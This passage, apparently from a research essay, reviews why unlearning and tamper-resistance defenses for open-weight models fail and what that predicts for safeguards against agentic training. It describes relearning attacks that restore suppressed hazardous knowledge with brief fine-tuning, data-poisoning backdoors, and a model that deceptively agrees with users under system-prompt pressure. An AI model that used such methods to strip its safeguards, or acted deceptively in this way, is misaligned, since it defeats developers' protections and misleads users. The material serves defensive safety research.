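# What Failed Unlearning Defenses Predict About Safeguards Against Agentic Training

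## The defenses, the attacker and the question

An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, is an AI model whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and change. In recent years researchers have tried to build versions that lack dangerous knowledge, for instance about pathogens, and that nobody can cheaply train to regain it. Most of these defenses failed when other researchers tested them, often after brief further training. Those failures matter for a newer idea of releasing a capable model that people can use as a tool but can't easily train into an autonomous agent. This safeguard would suppress a way of acting rather than knowledge, and it isn't obvious whether it would fail for the same reasons.

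### What goes away when the weights are public

A closed model runs on its developer's servers, so the developer can filter its inputs and outputs, check who the customers are, watch for misuse, and repair or withdraw the model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then went back to the old version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast this with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month that the company cannot take back.

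Developers can publish filters alongside the weights, but a user who runs the model on their own machine can leave them out. Hosting sites can delete copies, which is an obstacle for casual users. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that a determined user can still find a copy elsewhere, and that developers cannot make anyone install a fix. So the only safeguard that reliably stays with an open-weight model is whatever the developer built into the weights, and the user can change those too. Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, and that developers can at most make this onerous.

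Developers release weights anyway, for good reasons. Outside researchers can study the model, small organizations can adapt it to a minority language or a medical office, and users can keep sensitive data on their own computers. Open models also trail the best closed models by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

### Training and unlearning

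Developers first pretrain a language model on text, often trillions of word fragments. Fine-tuning then trains the resulting model further on a smaller dataset or task. Each fine-tuning step adjusts the weights slightly after a batch of examples, and researchers often measure the strength of an attack by the number of steps.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model learns to imitate example answers. A hospital might use SFT to train a model on a few thousand of its own discharge letters so that it writes new ones in the same style. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own attempts, and training adjusts it towards those that score well. For example, the model might write programs, which software runs against a set of tests, rewarding the ones that pass.

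LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a way to do either with less computation. It freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Suppose one layer of a model holds a table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers. Full fine-tuning can change all 16.8 million of them. LoRA might instead learn two tables, one of 4,096 by 8 and one of 8 by 4,096, and add their product to the original, which leaves about 65,500 numbers to train. The product is the same size as the original table but can change it in only eight independent directions, which is what "low-rank" means. This limited change is often enough. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) recounts that Lermen and colleagues used LoRA to undo the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a Meta model from 2023, for under $200 of computing.

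Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge or abilities while keeping the rest. It needs two collections of data. The forget set holds the material whose effect the developer wants to remove, and the retain set holds material on which the model must perform as before. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, used biology papers and security-related documents from the code-sharing site GitHub as forget sets, and Wikipedia text as the retain set. Their method, RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), fine-tunes the model to minimize a sum of two penalties:

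total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

Minimizing the forget loss moves the model's internal activity on forget-set text toward a fixed random pattern, from which the later layers can extract little useful information. The retain loss keeps activity on ordinary text close to what it was in the original model. The number α sets the weight of the retain loss relative to the forget loss.

Relearning is fine-tuning an unlearned model until the suppressed knowledge returns. Tamper resistance is how much fine-tuning or other modification of the weights a safeguard can withstand. A safeguard that still works after 500 fine-tuning steps is more tamper-resistant than one that fails after 50.

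### The WMDP benchmark

Most results in this field are scores on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a test also by Li and colleagues. It consists of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses will score about 25%.

The name includes the word "proxy" because a public list of questions about how to build weapons would itself be a hazard. Academics and technical consultants instead wrote questions about precursors, neighbors and components of the dangerous knowledge. A question on laboratory techniques for reconstructing viruses is closer to that knowledge than one on basic cell biology, but it still doesn't provide instructions for making a weapon. At least two experts from different organizations checked each question, and the writers removed any that reviewers flagged as sensitive.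 The project cost over $200,000.

Zephyr-7B, a small open model, answered 63.7% of the biology questions correctly before unlearning with RMU and 31.2% afterwards. RMU removed 32.5 of the 38.7 points by which the model had beaten guessing. The model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test covering 57 subjects, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. An attack on the unlearned model is more successful the closer it brings the biology score back to 63.7%.

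Li and colleagues caution that a model that does badly on WMDP probably lacks knowledge it would need to help an attacker, but one that does well isn't necessarily dangerous, since it may be unable to combine what it knows into the many steps of making a weapon. This caveat matters here because WMDP measures recall, one question at a time, while a safeguard against agents would have to suppress the ability to carry out a long sequence of steps.

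Li and colleagues presented unlearning mainly as a method for companies that serve closed models, where the attacker sees only the model's outputs. It was later used to defend against attackers who hold the weights, and they are much harder to stop.

### The attacker and the defender

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced TAR, a defense that trains the model against simulated attacks. It also described the contest between defender and attacker in a way that fits the rest of the field reasonably well. The defender builds a safeguard into the weights and publishes them. The attacker, who has unrestricted access to the weights, then modifies them within some compute limit. A safeguard is tamper-resistant if the model still scores well on a safety measure after a wide range of strong attacks. For hazardous knowledge, that measure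 is the model's error rate on WMDP.

A developer could make a model perfectly tamper-resistant by overwriting its weights with random noise. A small amount of fine-tuning would not restore its dangerous capabilities, but the model would also be useless. Tamirisa and colleagues therefore score the released model on general ability as well as tamper resistance.

The limit on computing is justified because an attacker who could spend a significant fraction of what pretraining cost could train a model without any safeguard instead of breaking this one. Below that ceiling, the choice of budget is a matter of judgment. Tamirisa and colleagues mention 500 steps of fine-tuning as a reasonable limit. That looks generous to the defender, since Casper and colleagues estimate that even attacks of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear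 how much the difficulty of obtaining suitable training data would hinder an attacker.

The defender is also at a disadvantage because they move first. The attacker can study the finished safeguard, try one training setting after another, and stop at the first that works. The defender has to anticipate every setting the attacker might try, and can't patch the copies already in circulation.

So far attackers have mostly won. Casper and colleagues report that fine-tuning has consistently undone unlearning within dozens of steps. Developers of defenses often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but the most that outside testers have confirmed for such methods is several hundred. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) says that fewer than 100 training examples can reverse unlearning. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi,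 2026) still starts from the premise that unlearning applied after pretraining is quickly undone. The main exception is keeping dangerous material out of the pretraining data altogether, which *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found to withstand up to 10,000 steps.

Numbers like these are hard to compare across papers because studies differ in the attacks they try, the attacker they assume and how they measure results. An attack of "several hundred steps" in one paper may be much weaker than an attack of the same length in another. *TamperBench* (2026) is a toolkit built to address this by running nine attacks on 21 models under common conditions.

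### A tool that resists becoming an agent

An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and responding to the results. Agentic training is fine-tuning or RL that teaches a model to do this. The proposal at issue is to release the weights of a model that is good at answering questions, writing and reasoning, with a safeguard that makes agentic training slow, expensive or ineffective.

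People who would restrict advanced AI to tools have the most reason to want safeguards against agentic training. In *Keep the Future Human*, an essay revised in March 2025, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2023) argues for not building artificial general intelligence or superintelligence and building something else instead. According to the essay's website, the danger lies in combining autonomy, generality and high capability. A program that bids in auctions is autonomous but has little generality or capability, while AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, is highly capable but narrow. Systems that combine two of the properties are more useful and riskier, and Aguirre would have nobody build a system with all three. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes a related proposal for a "Scientist AI" that would help with research and estimate the risks of other systems' actions without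 being an agent itself. One suggested way to keep it from becoming an agent is to use a training objective that doesn't depend on interacting with the real world.

Open weights pose a problem for both proposals. A capable, general model without autonomy has two of Aguirre's three properties, and agentic training can add the third. The developer of a Scientist AI chooses its training objective, but someone who downloads the weights can train it further with a different one. Anyone who wants capable AI to remain a tool must therefore either keep the weights private, and give up the benefits of releasing them, or find a safeguard that still works after people with the weights try to remove it.

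Safeguards against agentic training also matter because knowledge defenses may depend on them. *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* (2026) describes how an agent can get around unlearning by looking up what it no longer knows. If this is common, anyone who can turn a model into a competent agent can also recover its missing knowledge through search.

Even if the safeguard worked, its value would be open to dispute. It would do little if a comparable open model without it were available, since the attacker would use that one instead. Some agentic behavior also requires no further training. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes prompting a model to use tools, which leaves its weights unchanged, from SFT and RL. The safeguard would therefore be useful only if the released model were a poor agent to begin with, and today's open models are not. On *AgentFloor*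 (2026), a benchmark of 30 tasks in six tiers of difficulty, the best of 16 open-weight models, none larger than 32 billion parameters, matched OpenAI's GPT-5 overall. GPT-5 did better mainly on long tasks that require planning under lasting constraints, and neither model was very reliable there. If there is something left to protect in models of that size, it is probably this ability to plan over long tasks.

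### Arguing from causes

Nobody appears to have published a test of a safeguard built to block agentic training as such. Such a test would take a model with the safeguard, let an attacker fine-tune it on records of completed tasks or train it by RL, and measure its performance on long tasks before and after. The existing work comes near this from several sides:

- Li, Sun and Weng (2025), in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, suppressed skills such as solving math problems and writing Python, with a relative drop of over 80% in the target skill for their better method. That figure measures suppression and leaves open whether the skill would return under fine-tuning.
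- *Token Buncher* (2025) is a defense against harmful RL, but the harm it targets is unsafe answers.
- OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025) describes agentic training of an open-weight model, gpt-oss, with web browsing for biology and a coding environment for cybersecurity. The aim was to find out how dangerous the model could become. It had no safeguard against agentic training to break.

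The remaining option is to argue from causes. We can take a defense that broke, such as TAR or representation noising (which scrambles a model's internal representations of harmful text), find out what broke it, and ask whether the same cause would be present if the defense targeted the skill of acting as an agent. If so, the defense would fail there too.

The answer can depend on why the defense failed, as two hypothetical cases show. Suppose a defense failed because the dangerous knowledge was still in the weights and the defense had only blocked the usual route to it. That cause doesn't depend on the target being a set of facts, so a safeguard that only blocked the route to agentic behavior should fail too. Now suppose a defense failed because the attacker could fine-tune on a few textbooks that contained the missing facts. Whether this failure carries over depends on how easily the attacker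 can get recorded agentic tasks or an RL environment, and on how much of either the training requires. Getting enough of either could be harder or easier than finding textbooks.

The explanation of why a defense failed is often the weakest part of such an argument, because a test can show that the defense broke under a certain setting without showing the cause. A future safeguard might also work in a way that none of the broken ones did. Any prediction made this way is therefore an inference, and readers need to see its evidence and its weakest step to judge it.

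## How a behavioral skill differs from a set of facts

A behavioral skill, such as working as an agent, is a general way of acting that applies to cases the model has never seen. An attacker who wants to restore a skill is mostly in a better position than one who wants to restore facts.

### Birth dates and debugging

Suppose a model has lost everyone's date of birth, and an attacker fine-tunes it on the birth dates of 100 composers. The model can now give those 100 dates, but they don't help it work out when a 101st composer was born. If that date is really gone from the weights, the model will guess the right day about once in 365 tries, even if someone tells it the year, so the attacker has to supply every date they want the model to know.

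Suppose the model has lost the ability to debug programs, and the attacker fine-tunes it on 100 worked examples of debugging. The examples will help even with bugs they don't cover, because they all involve reproducing the error, narrowing down its source, changing something and running the program again. The attacker needs enough examples to teach this method, and that number doesn't grow with the number of possible bugs.

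This also affects how researchers can tell whether unlearning worked. If fine-tuning a model on some independent facts brings back others, the others must still have been in the weights. The same result would be ambiguous for a skill like debugging, because practice on some programs improves performance on others whether or not the model could debug before.

Real targets are rarely as easy to isolate as birth dates. Facts can imply one another, and Yoon, Jun and No (2026) ask in *Position* whether a model that must forget that Paris is the capital of France should also avoid saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. Hazardous biology mixes facts with skills, because troubleshooting a failed experiment has a lot in common with debugging. It's probably best to place targets on a range, with birth dates at one end and agentic skill near the other.

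### What a developer would put in the forget set

A developer who wants a model to unlearn facts about viruses can fill the forget set with virology papers. The obvious choice for removing agentic skill is trajectories, the full records of multi-step tasks.

In a trajectory where an agent repairs a failing test in a software project, the agent makes a plan, runs a command, reads the output, notices that its repair has broken something else, and tries again. People want all of these abilities in an ordinary chatbot. They ask it to plan a house move, write a command that resizes their photos, or explain an error message, and they expect a better answer when they point out a mistake. A retain set that protected all these abilities would contain much of what the forget set was supposed to remove.

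*Youtu-LLM* (2025), which describes a small model from the Chinese company Tencent, treats ordinary math as agentic training data. The training data includes about 1.4 million worked solutions to math problems, or 20 billion tokens (word fragments). No outside environment responds when a model solves an equation, but the paper argues that the solutions still teach planning, execution and reflection. If this is right, it will be hard to train a model to be good at math without also teaching it part of what an agent does.

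A developer might instead target the circumstances in which a model behaves a certain way. Tang and Khanna (2026) did this for deception in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*. They found that QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, would answer a trivia question correctly when asked neutrally but agree with a user's wrong answer if its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) told it to please the user. The model needs the fact to answer honestly, so there is no text to suppress. They therefore built their forget set from pairs, each containing the same question with and without pressure to please the user and the model's own answer to each version, and kept only the pairs in which the answer flipped.

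The simplest way to use these pairs is to train the model to respond under pressure exactly as it does without pressure. This removed almost all of the deception, but it also taught the model to ignore its system prompt, which Tang and Khanna call context blindness. The model stopped following harmless instructions and keeping secrets it was supposed to keep. Their own method, PACT, adds a short passage to the model's reasoning in which the model acknowledges the pressure and declines to act on it. PACT also trains the model on harmless uses of the system prompt. On two models with 32 billion parameters, deception fell from 50–67% to 1–2.5%, and the models still followed their system prompts in the harmless cases.

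So a developer can target a behavior without a list of facts, provided they can also specify the legitimate uses of the same context. A similar safeguard against agents might pair a request made with tools available and the same request made without them. Legitimate uses would be much harder to specify for agents, since a model that has learned to disregard tool results might also disregard a document that a user pastes in. This is an inference from a single study of deception, and its weakest assumption is that a long task depends on context in the same way as one dishonest answer.

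### Derived capabilities

Some researchers would object to calling any of this unlearning. Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the word for deleting the influence of a specified set of training data. Let D be everything the model was trained on and F the forget set. Unlearning succeeds approximately if

distance(unlearned model, model retrained from scratch on D without F) ≤ τ

where τ is the tolerance. Because training involves chance, the distance is between the distributions of models that the two procedures would produce, and researchers can measure it in the models' weights or in their behavior. By this standard, lowering a model's WMDP score is only capability suppression. Nobody picked out a subset of the training data to delete, and nobody compared the result with a model that had never seen it.

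Deletion is difficult because of what the paper calls "derived capabilities", which plausibly come from training on F and generalize beyond the examples in it, such as reasoning skills and habits of tool use. Suppose a company trains a model on math solutions it had no right to use, and later has to remove their influence. If the model refuses the problems in that dataset but still solves other hard problems that it couldn't have solved without the dataset, the influence is still there. Yoon and colleagues recommend testing on new problems of the same kind, and checking whether harmless fine-tuning brings the ability back faster than it would appear in the retrained model.

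Under the retraining-based definition of unlearning, the unlearned model must lose a derived capability to the extent that a model retrained without the forgotten data lacks it. For agentic skill, this standard is weaker than what a safety-minded developer wants. A model retrained without any of the trajectories in its training data might still be a passable agent, having learned planning from math, commands from software manuals and error recovery from programming forums. Perfectly unlearning the trajectories would leave those abilities in place, whereas the safeguard is supposed to make the model a poor agent wherever the skill came from.

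In the paper's terms, the safeguard is therefore a policy goal. Someone has to decide where help with a long task ends and agency begins, because that line can't be read off a dataset. Yoon and colleagues describe the same difficulty with dangerous chemistry, where a developer might block only step-by-step instructions for weapons or might also block much of the surrounding science.

Behavior is hard to remove even with a well-defined forget set. Yoon and colleagues cite experiments on data poisoning, in which someone plants examples in the training data to induce a hidden behavior. The forget set in those experiments consisted of exactly the planted examples, which is close to the best case for the defender, yet existing unlearning methods often failed to remove the behavior.

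### Where a missing ability can come from

A model whose weights lack a fact has to get it from outside. This is probably why filtering the pretraining data has held up better than unlearning. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, over ten times what defenses applied after pretraining could withstand. They did not withstand fine-tuning combined with retrieval, which supplies the missing knowledge more quickly by putting relevant passages in the prompt.

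A model, by contrast, can learn a skill through reinforcement learning without anyone showing it how to do the task. Reinforcement learning could also teach it birth dates by rewarding correct guesses, but only if whoever scores the guesses already has the dates. Software tests can check whether a program works without describing how to debug it, so the attacker can train a skill that they couldn't demonstrate or even explain.

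Leaving every trajectory out of the pretraining data would probably protect less well than leaving out biology papers does. This is an inference from the general fact that reinforcement learning teaches methods of solving tasks. Its weakest step is the assumption that a model that has seen no trajectories would still succeed occasionally, which it must do before there is anything to reward.

### Experiments that suppressed a skill

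In their 2025 work on skill unlearning, Li and colleagues tried to remove individual skills from language models. They recorded the internal activity of four models, ranging from 2 to 70 billion parameters, on school math problems and short Python exercises. They also tested removing individual languages, using questions about passages in seven languages. Their better method, Key Space Detection, reduced performance on the target skill by over 80%, usually while reducing performance on other skills and general knowledge by less than 10%. These are relative drops, so a model that went from 50% to 10% on a test would have lost 80%.

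The method relies on requests for the same skill producing similar activity inside the model. The researchers calculate the average activity of each neuron on, for example, math problems, and set a range around it. Together the ranges form a box in a space with one dimension per neuron. If the activity from a new request falls inside the box, the software stops the model and prints a message that the request is invalid.

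This is a filter that leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who downloads the model can run it without the filter. Li and colleagues did not test relearning, which would have had little point because the model still had the skill. They mention as an advantage that their methods don't affect a model's ability to learn new things, which is the opposite of what a tamper-resistant safeguard needs.

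Li and colleagues' less successful attempts are more informative about agents. A second method, which adjusts neurons one at a time, could not make Llama 3 8B worse at German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic without also making it significantly worse in at least one other language. An older technique, which permanently switches off the neurons that matter most to a skill, removed math while preserving coding. But switching off as few as 0.01% of the neurons to remove coding made the model produce nonsense. Li and colleagues suspect that the two skills share neurons. Two limitations they acknowledge also apply to agentic skill: their methods can only remove abilities that a dataset can capture, and skills that depend closely on each other would need finer analysis.

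In *Reveal and Release*, Xie, Teng and colleagues (2025) changed the weights of Llama 3 8B to remove its coding ability. They asked the model to write code, trained a LoRA module on its answers, and subtracted the module from the model. To repair the damage, they trained a second module on math problems and added it, then subtracted another coding module. The score on MBPP+, a test of short Python programs, fell from 56.6% to zero, while the score on grade-school math fell from 74% to 65%. On Mistral 7B, the coding score also fell to zero but the math score rose, presumably because the repair step trains on math. RMU reduced Llama's MBPP+ score only to 15.9%, but left math intact.

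Xie and colleagues also did not try to train the skill back in, so the score of zero may not mean complete removal. Their intermediate scores hint at what retraining might have done. After the first subtraction, the model solved 5.3% of the problems in MBPP, the simpler version of the coding test. Adding the module trained on math alone doubled this to 10.6%.

The effect was larger in another of their experiments, which aimed to stop the model from recognizing people's names while it continued to recognize organizations, places, dates and concepts. They measured recognition by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed names and false alarms. Successive subtractions lowered the score for people from 0.54 to 0.03 at its lowest. Training on the other four categories then raised it to 0.32, and a further subtraction left it at 0.14. Part of that rebound was general repair, since the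 subtractions had also damaged the four categories the model was meant to keep. Still, training on permitted tasks brought back much of the forbidden one, which wouldn't happen with separate facts such as birth dates.

If agentic skill behaves the same way, someone who fine-tunes a safeguarded model, for example to improve its coding, might accidentally weaken the safeguard. The evidence is a by-product of one procedure on fairly simple skills. The argument is weakest where it generalizes from recognizing names to agentic work, because recognizing a person's name and recognizing a company's name are much more alike than writing a function and running a project.

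Of these three studies, only Tang and Khanna tested relearning. Ten steps of fine-tuning on dishonest answers could restore most of the deception, but were far less effective at inducing dishonesty on questions where the original model had stayed honest. This suggests that the earlier training had left the old tendency in place, since fine-tuning that had to teach dishonesty from scratch should have worked about equally well on both groups of questions. When Tang and Khanna added a defense modeled on TAR, which simulates the attack during training, the model withstood the ten-step attack. However, each training step then took ten times as much compute, and the model became worse at using its context.

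### Is agentic skill already in the weights?

An attacker needs less training to elicit an ability the model's weights already hold than to teach the model a new one. Similarly, a chess player who hasn't played for ten years needs a few games to play well again, while a beginner needs months. Both improve with practice, and the clearest sign that an ability was already there is how little practice it takes to bring it out.

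In *LIMI*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) appear to show that a model can learn agentic skill from very little training data. They fine-tuned GLM-4.5, an open-weight model with 355 billion parameters, on 78 trajectories. Four doctoral students produced these by working with OpenAI's GPT-5 on software and research tasks at a command line, repeating each task until they had a successful run. The model's score on AgencyBench, a set of ten demanding multi-part tasks, rose from 45.1% to 73.5%.

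The number 78 is a little misleading because the trajectories were long. They averaged 42,400 tokens, and the longest had 152,000, so the whole set came to about 3.3 million tokens. That is still a small amount of training data, but much more than 78 questions and answers would contain.

More importantly, GLM-4.5 was already an agent before it was trained on the 78 trajectories. As Xiao and colleagues note, its developers built it for reasoning, coding and agentic tasks, and its tool calls succeeded 90.6% of the time. Among the models compared without further training, it had the highest AgencyBench score. The trajectories improved how it worked through long tasks, but this result doesn't show how many it would take to make an agent out of a model that had never used a tool.

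Xiao and colleagues also fine-tuned GLM-4.5 on three existing collections of trajectories:

| Training data | Examples | AgencyBench score |
|---|---|---|
| None (original GLM-4.5) | 0 | 45.1% |
| LIMI | 78 | 73.5% |
| CC-Bench trajectories | 260 | 29.2% |
| Web agent dataset | 7,610 | 36.7% |
| Code agent dataset | 10,000 | 47.8% |

Two of the larger collections made the model worse. Xiao and colleagues conclude that careful selection matters more than quantity, and the table offers limited support for this. An attacker couldn't expect an improvement from just any recorded tasks.

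However, there are reasons to discount the headline figure. The paper's example of a user request, building the board game Gomoku in five stages, closely matches one of the ten benchmark tasks. It may only be an illustration, but it leaves some doubt about how different the training tasks were from the test. The gains were also much smaller on seven other tests of tool use, coding and scientific computing, where the average rose from about 42% to 46%. The largest of these gains was on a simulated retail help desk, from 36.8% to 45.6%.

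A second study found a similar pattern across models of different sizes. In *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026), the CodeArts Model Team selected 752 Python trajectories by automatic scoring, trained several open-weight models on them, and tested the models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. A model with 30 billion parameters improved from 26.6% to 43.4%, and one with 106 billion from 42.2% to 48.4%. Two models with over 200 billion parameters, which started at 66.8% and 73.8%, gained only about two points each.

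The team's explanation for the smallest model's result is that it became much more likely to write commands that would run and to finish and submit tasks. This sounds like elicitation, in that the model already had much of the necessary programming ability and the trajectories taught it how to behave in the testing environment. The CodeArts team says that a few good trajectories are enough once a model adequately understands code and tools.

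Some of their results look more like acquisition. They also trained a large model on 924 trajectories in ArkTS, a programming language for Huawei's HarmonyOS with little public code. The share of its projects that compiled rose from 42.8% to 61.3%, and it made fewer errors from writing code that the related language TypeScript allows but ArkTS forbids. The model seems to have learned some new rules from the same trajectories that improved its work as an agent. Elicitation and acquisition can evidently happen in the same training run, which makes it hard to classify a whole experiment as one or the other.

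Developers who build agents from the ground up use far more data. *Youtu-LLM* trained a model with only 2 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens of trajectories before the usual fine-tuning, about 60,000 times as much as the LIMI set. The trajectories included 70 billion tokens of code execution, 60 billion of research tasks, 25 billion of structured reasoning, 20 billion of math, and 25 billion of tool use, planning and similar tasks. The paper argues that small models need to learn agency early. Its model scored 37.9% on a test of coding-agent abilities, compared with 25.1% for Qwen3 1.7B, a model of similar size.

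Large models are also trained this way. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes an open-weight model with 320 billion parameters whose developers built more than one million tasks from software repositories, each in its own container where an agent could run commands. They ran an agent on every task, kept the valid and complete trajectories, and trained the model on these before SFT and reinforcement learning. They generated their own trajectories because existing ones were scarce and covered a narrow range of tasks.

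The large corpora and the small curated sets are consistent with each other. GLM-4.5 could benefit from 78 trajectories because its developers had already trained it as an agent, and a future attacker who starts from IQuest-Q1 will benefit from the work that went into a million tasks. The large figures aren't minimums, because developers who want to compete on benchmarks use as much data as helps, while an attacker may be content with a mediocre agent.

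A safeguard's effectiveness depends heavily on what the developer did before adding it. Suppose a company trains a model as an agent and then suppresses the skill, leaving most of the underlying ability in the weights. An attacker would need to elicit that ability, and a few million tokens of good trajectories might be enough. This is an inference from LIMI and from the quick return of deception in Tang and Khanna's experiment. Its main weakness is that a safeguarded model would have a defense designed to resist the training, and GLM-4.5 had none.

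If the company never gives the model any agentic training, the attacker has more to teach. But the model would still need to be good at planning, code and math to be worth releasing, and those skills would help the attacker. The attacker might also be able to afford the computing. Youtu-LLM's trajectories made up less than 2% of the tokens in its pretraining, so training on that many tokens would take far less computing than training a new model. Good trajectories could be harder to obtain, but Xiao and colleagues made theirs with GPT-5, and an attacker with access to any strong agent could record its work in the same way. Neither the LIMI nor the CodeArts experiments started from a capable model without agentic training, so this attacker might need anywhere from a few million tokens to 200 billion.

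## Unlearned abilities that return after a little fine-tuning

Most unlearning methods are short fine-tuning runs, and another short run can usually reverse them. The attacker often doesn't need the forgotten material, because training on related facts, or even on ordinary web text, brings much of it back. For facts, this is good evidence that the knowledge stayed in the weights. Researchers have also trained language models to hide skills and then recovered those skills with more training, which is probably the closest anyone has come to testing a safeguard against agentic training.

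### How the standard methods suppress knowledge

Developers train a language model to predict the next token of a text. The loss measures how badly it does:

L = −average of log p(next token | preceding tokens)

Ordinary training lowers L. Gradient ascent, which *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) lists among the most widely adopted unlearning methods, raises L on the forget set by minimizing its negative:

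loss = −L(forget set)

If the model gives the correct next word a probability of 90%, L for that word is 0.11. Lowering the probability to 1% raises L to 4.6, and lowering it to 0.01% raises L to 9.2. L has no upper limit, so training to raise it keeps changing the weights long after the model has stopped giving the right answer, which damages the model's other abilities.

Gradient difference tries to prevent this by adding ordinary training on the retain set:

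loss = −L(forget set) + α × L(retain set)

As in RMU, α is the weight of the retain loss, and with α = 0 the method is the same as gradient ascent. The extra term doesn't always help. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, used both methods to remove cybersecurity knowledge from Zephyr-7B. The model's score on the cybersecurity part of WMDP fell from 44.6% to about 24%, but its MMLU score also fell, from 58.6% to about 25%, which is what guessing would give. Gradient difference did less damage to the larger Qwen2.5-14B, whose MMLU score fell only from 78.8% to 72.6%. Researchers introduced negative preference optimization (NPO), a variant that compares the model's probabilities with the original model's, partly to avoid this kind of collapse.

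RMU, the method from Li and colleagues, works on the model's internal activity instead of its output probabilities. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) still counts it among the most widely used methods. Let h(x) be the list of numbers that a chosen layer produces when the model reads a token x, and h₀(x) the list that the original model produced there. The two penalties in RMU are then:

forget loss = average of ‖h(x) − c·u‖² over the forget set

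retain loss = average of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖² over the retain set

Here ‖ ‖² is the squared distance between two lists, u is a random direction fixed throughout training, and c sets how far to go in that direction. Every token of the forget set has the same target, c·u, so if training worked perfectly, the later layers would receive the same signal for questions about different viruses.

RMU's forget set doesn't have to consist of facts. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) describes RMU's forget data as containing the "knowledge or behavior" to remove, so a developer could try the method on trajectories.

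The losses used in gradient ascent, gradient difference and RMU contain no term for whether someone could still get the material out of the weights. A change that blocks access to a fact can lower these losses just as much as one that erases it.

### Retraining on some facts to recover others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, proposed a way to tell the difference. They define removal in terms of information theory. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the weights after training, and U the unlearning procedure. U has fully removed the answer if

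I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Suppose the question is whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. The answer is 1948, but we can imagine a world where it is 1949 and developers train a model and unlearn the date in exactly the same way. If the removal is complete, nobody could tell from the weights which of the two worlds a model came from. The definition covers only questions that general knowledge doesn't help to answer.

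Nobody can calculate this quantity for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. They unlearn a set of independent facts, fine-tune the model on 628 of them, and test it on another 157. The model can't infer the 157 facts from the 628, so if it does much better than guessing on the 157, the information must have come from its weights.

Most of the experiments used Llama 3 8B. Deeb and Roger tested RMU, gradient difference, and a method that trains the model on wrong answers. They applied these to three kinds of knowledge from pretraining: the years of 20th-century events, MMLU questions grouped into unrelated subjects, and a filtered version of WMDP. They unlearned the facts from plain text but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions, and they focused on models whose accuracy on the retain set had fallen by no more than 5%. Their measure is

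recovery rate = (held-out accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining) ÷ (held-out accuracy of the original model after the same retraining)

The original model gets the same retraining because practice with multiple-choice questions might help any model. The recovery rate was at least 88% for all the methods and all three kinds of pretrained knowledge.

Deeb and Roger tested whether the retain penalty had limited the unlearning. In the RMU experiments on historical dates, they weakened the penalty until accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%. Even in this badly damaged model, accuracy on the forgotten dates was high after retraining.

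Deeb and Roger got a different result for facts that the model had learned in fine-tuning. They invented people with random birth years, taught these to the model, and then made it unlearn them. After gradient difference or training on wrong answers, the recovery rate was below 35%, which is little better than guessing, since guessing alone would give at least 25%. After RMU, the recovery rate was still high. They suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse, and they warn that tests on fine-tuned facts can make an unlearning method look better than it is. To check that the birth years were independent, they gave the same retraining to a model that had never seen any of them, and it reached at most 31.2%.

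Deeb and Roger's attack can show that information is still in the weights, but not that it is gone. If an unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not uncover the others. To test the attack on a hard case, they built a model in which they knew the facts were still present. They taught it invented birth dates while changing only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of the dates while changing only the second half. Accuracy on the forgotten dates fell to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%.

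Deeb and Roger's method doesn't work for skills such as debugging, because practice on some tasks helps with others whether or not the model had the skill before. They therefore filtered out the WMDP questions that test skills, along with questions that rely on the same piece of information. They say it would be hard to build two sufficiently independent sets of questions for coding.

Their test therefore also can't distinguish hiding agentic skill from removing it. A researcher could instead compare how quickly a safeguarded model and a model without the skill improve under agentic training. Deeb and Roger point out that tests of relearning speed usually lack a reliable baseline of this kind. For agents, the baseline model would have to match the safeguarded model at coding and planning without ever having been trained as an agent, and it isn't clear that anyone could build such a model.

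### Recovery from a few examples or unrelated text

Deeb and Roger's attacker had hundreds of the forgotten facts. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning on ten examples from the retain set, which excludes the forgotten material, was often enough to restore unlearned abilities. They used LoRA to fine-tune versions of Zephyr-7B with different protections, then measured each version's accuracy on the biology questions in WMDP. The unprotected model scored 64.4%.

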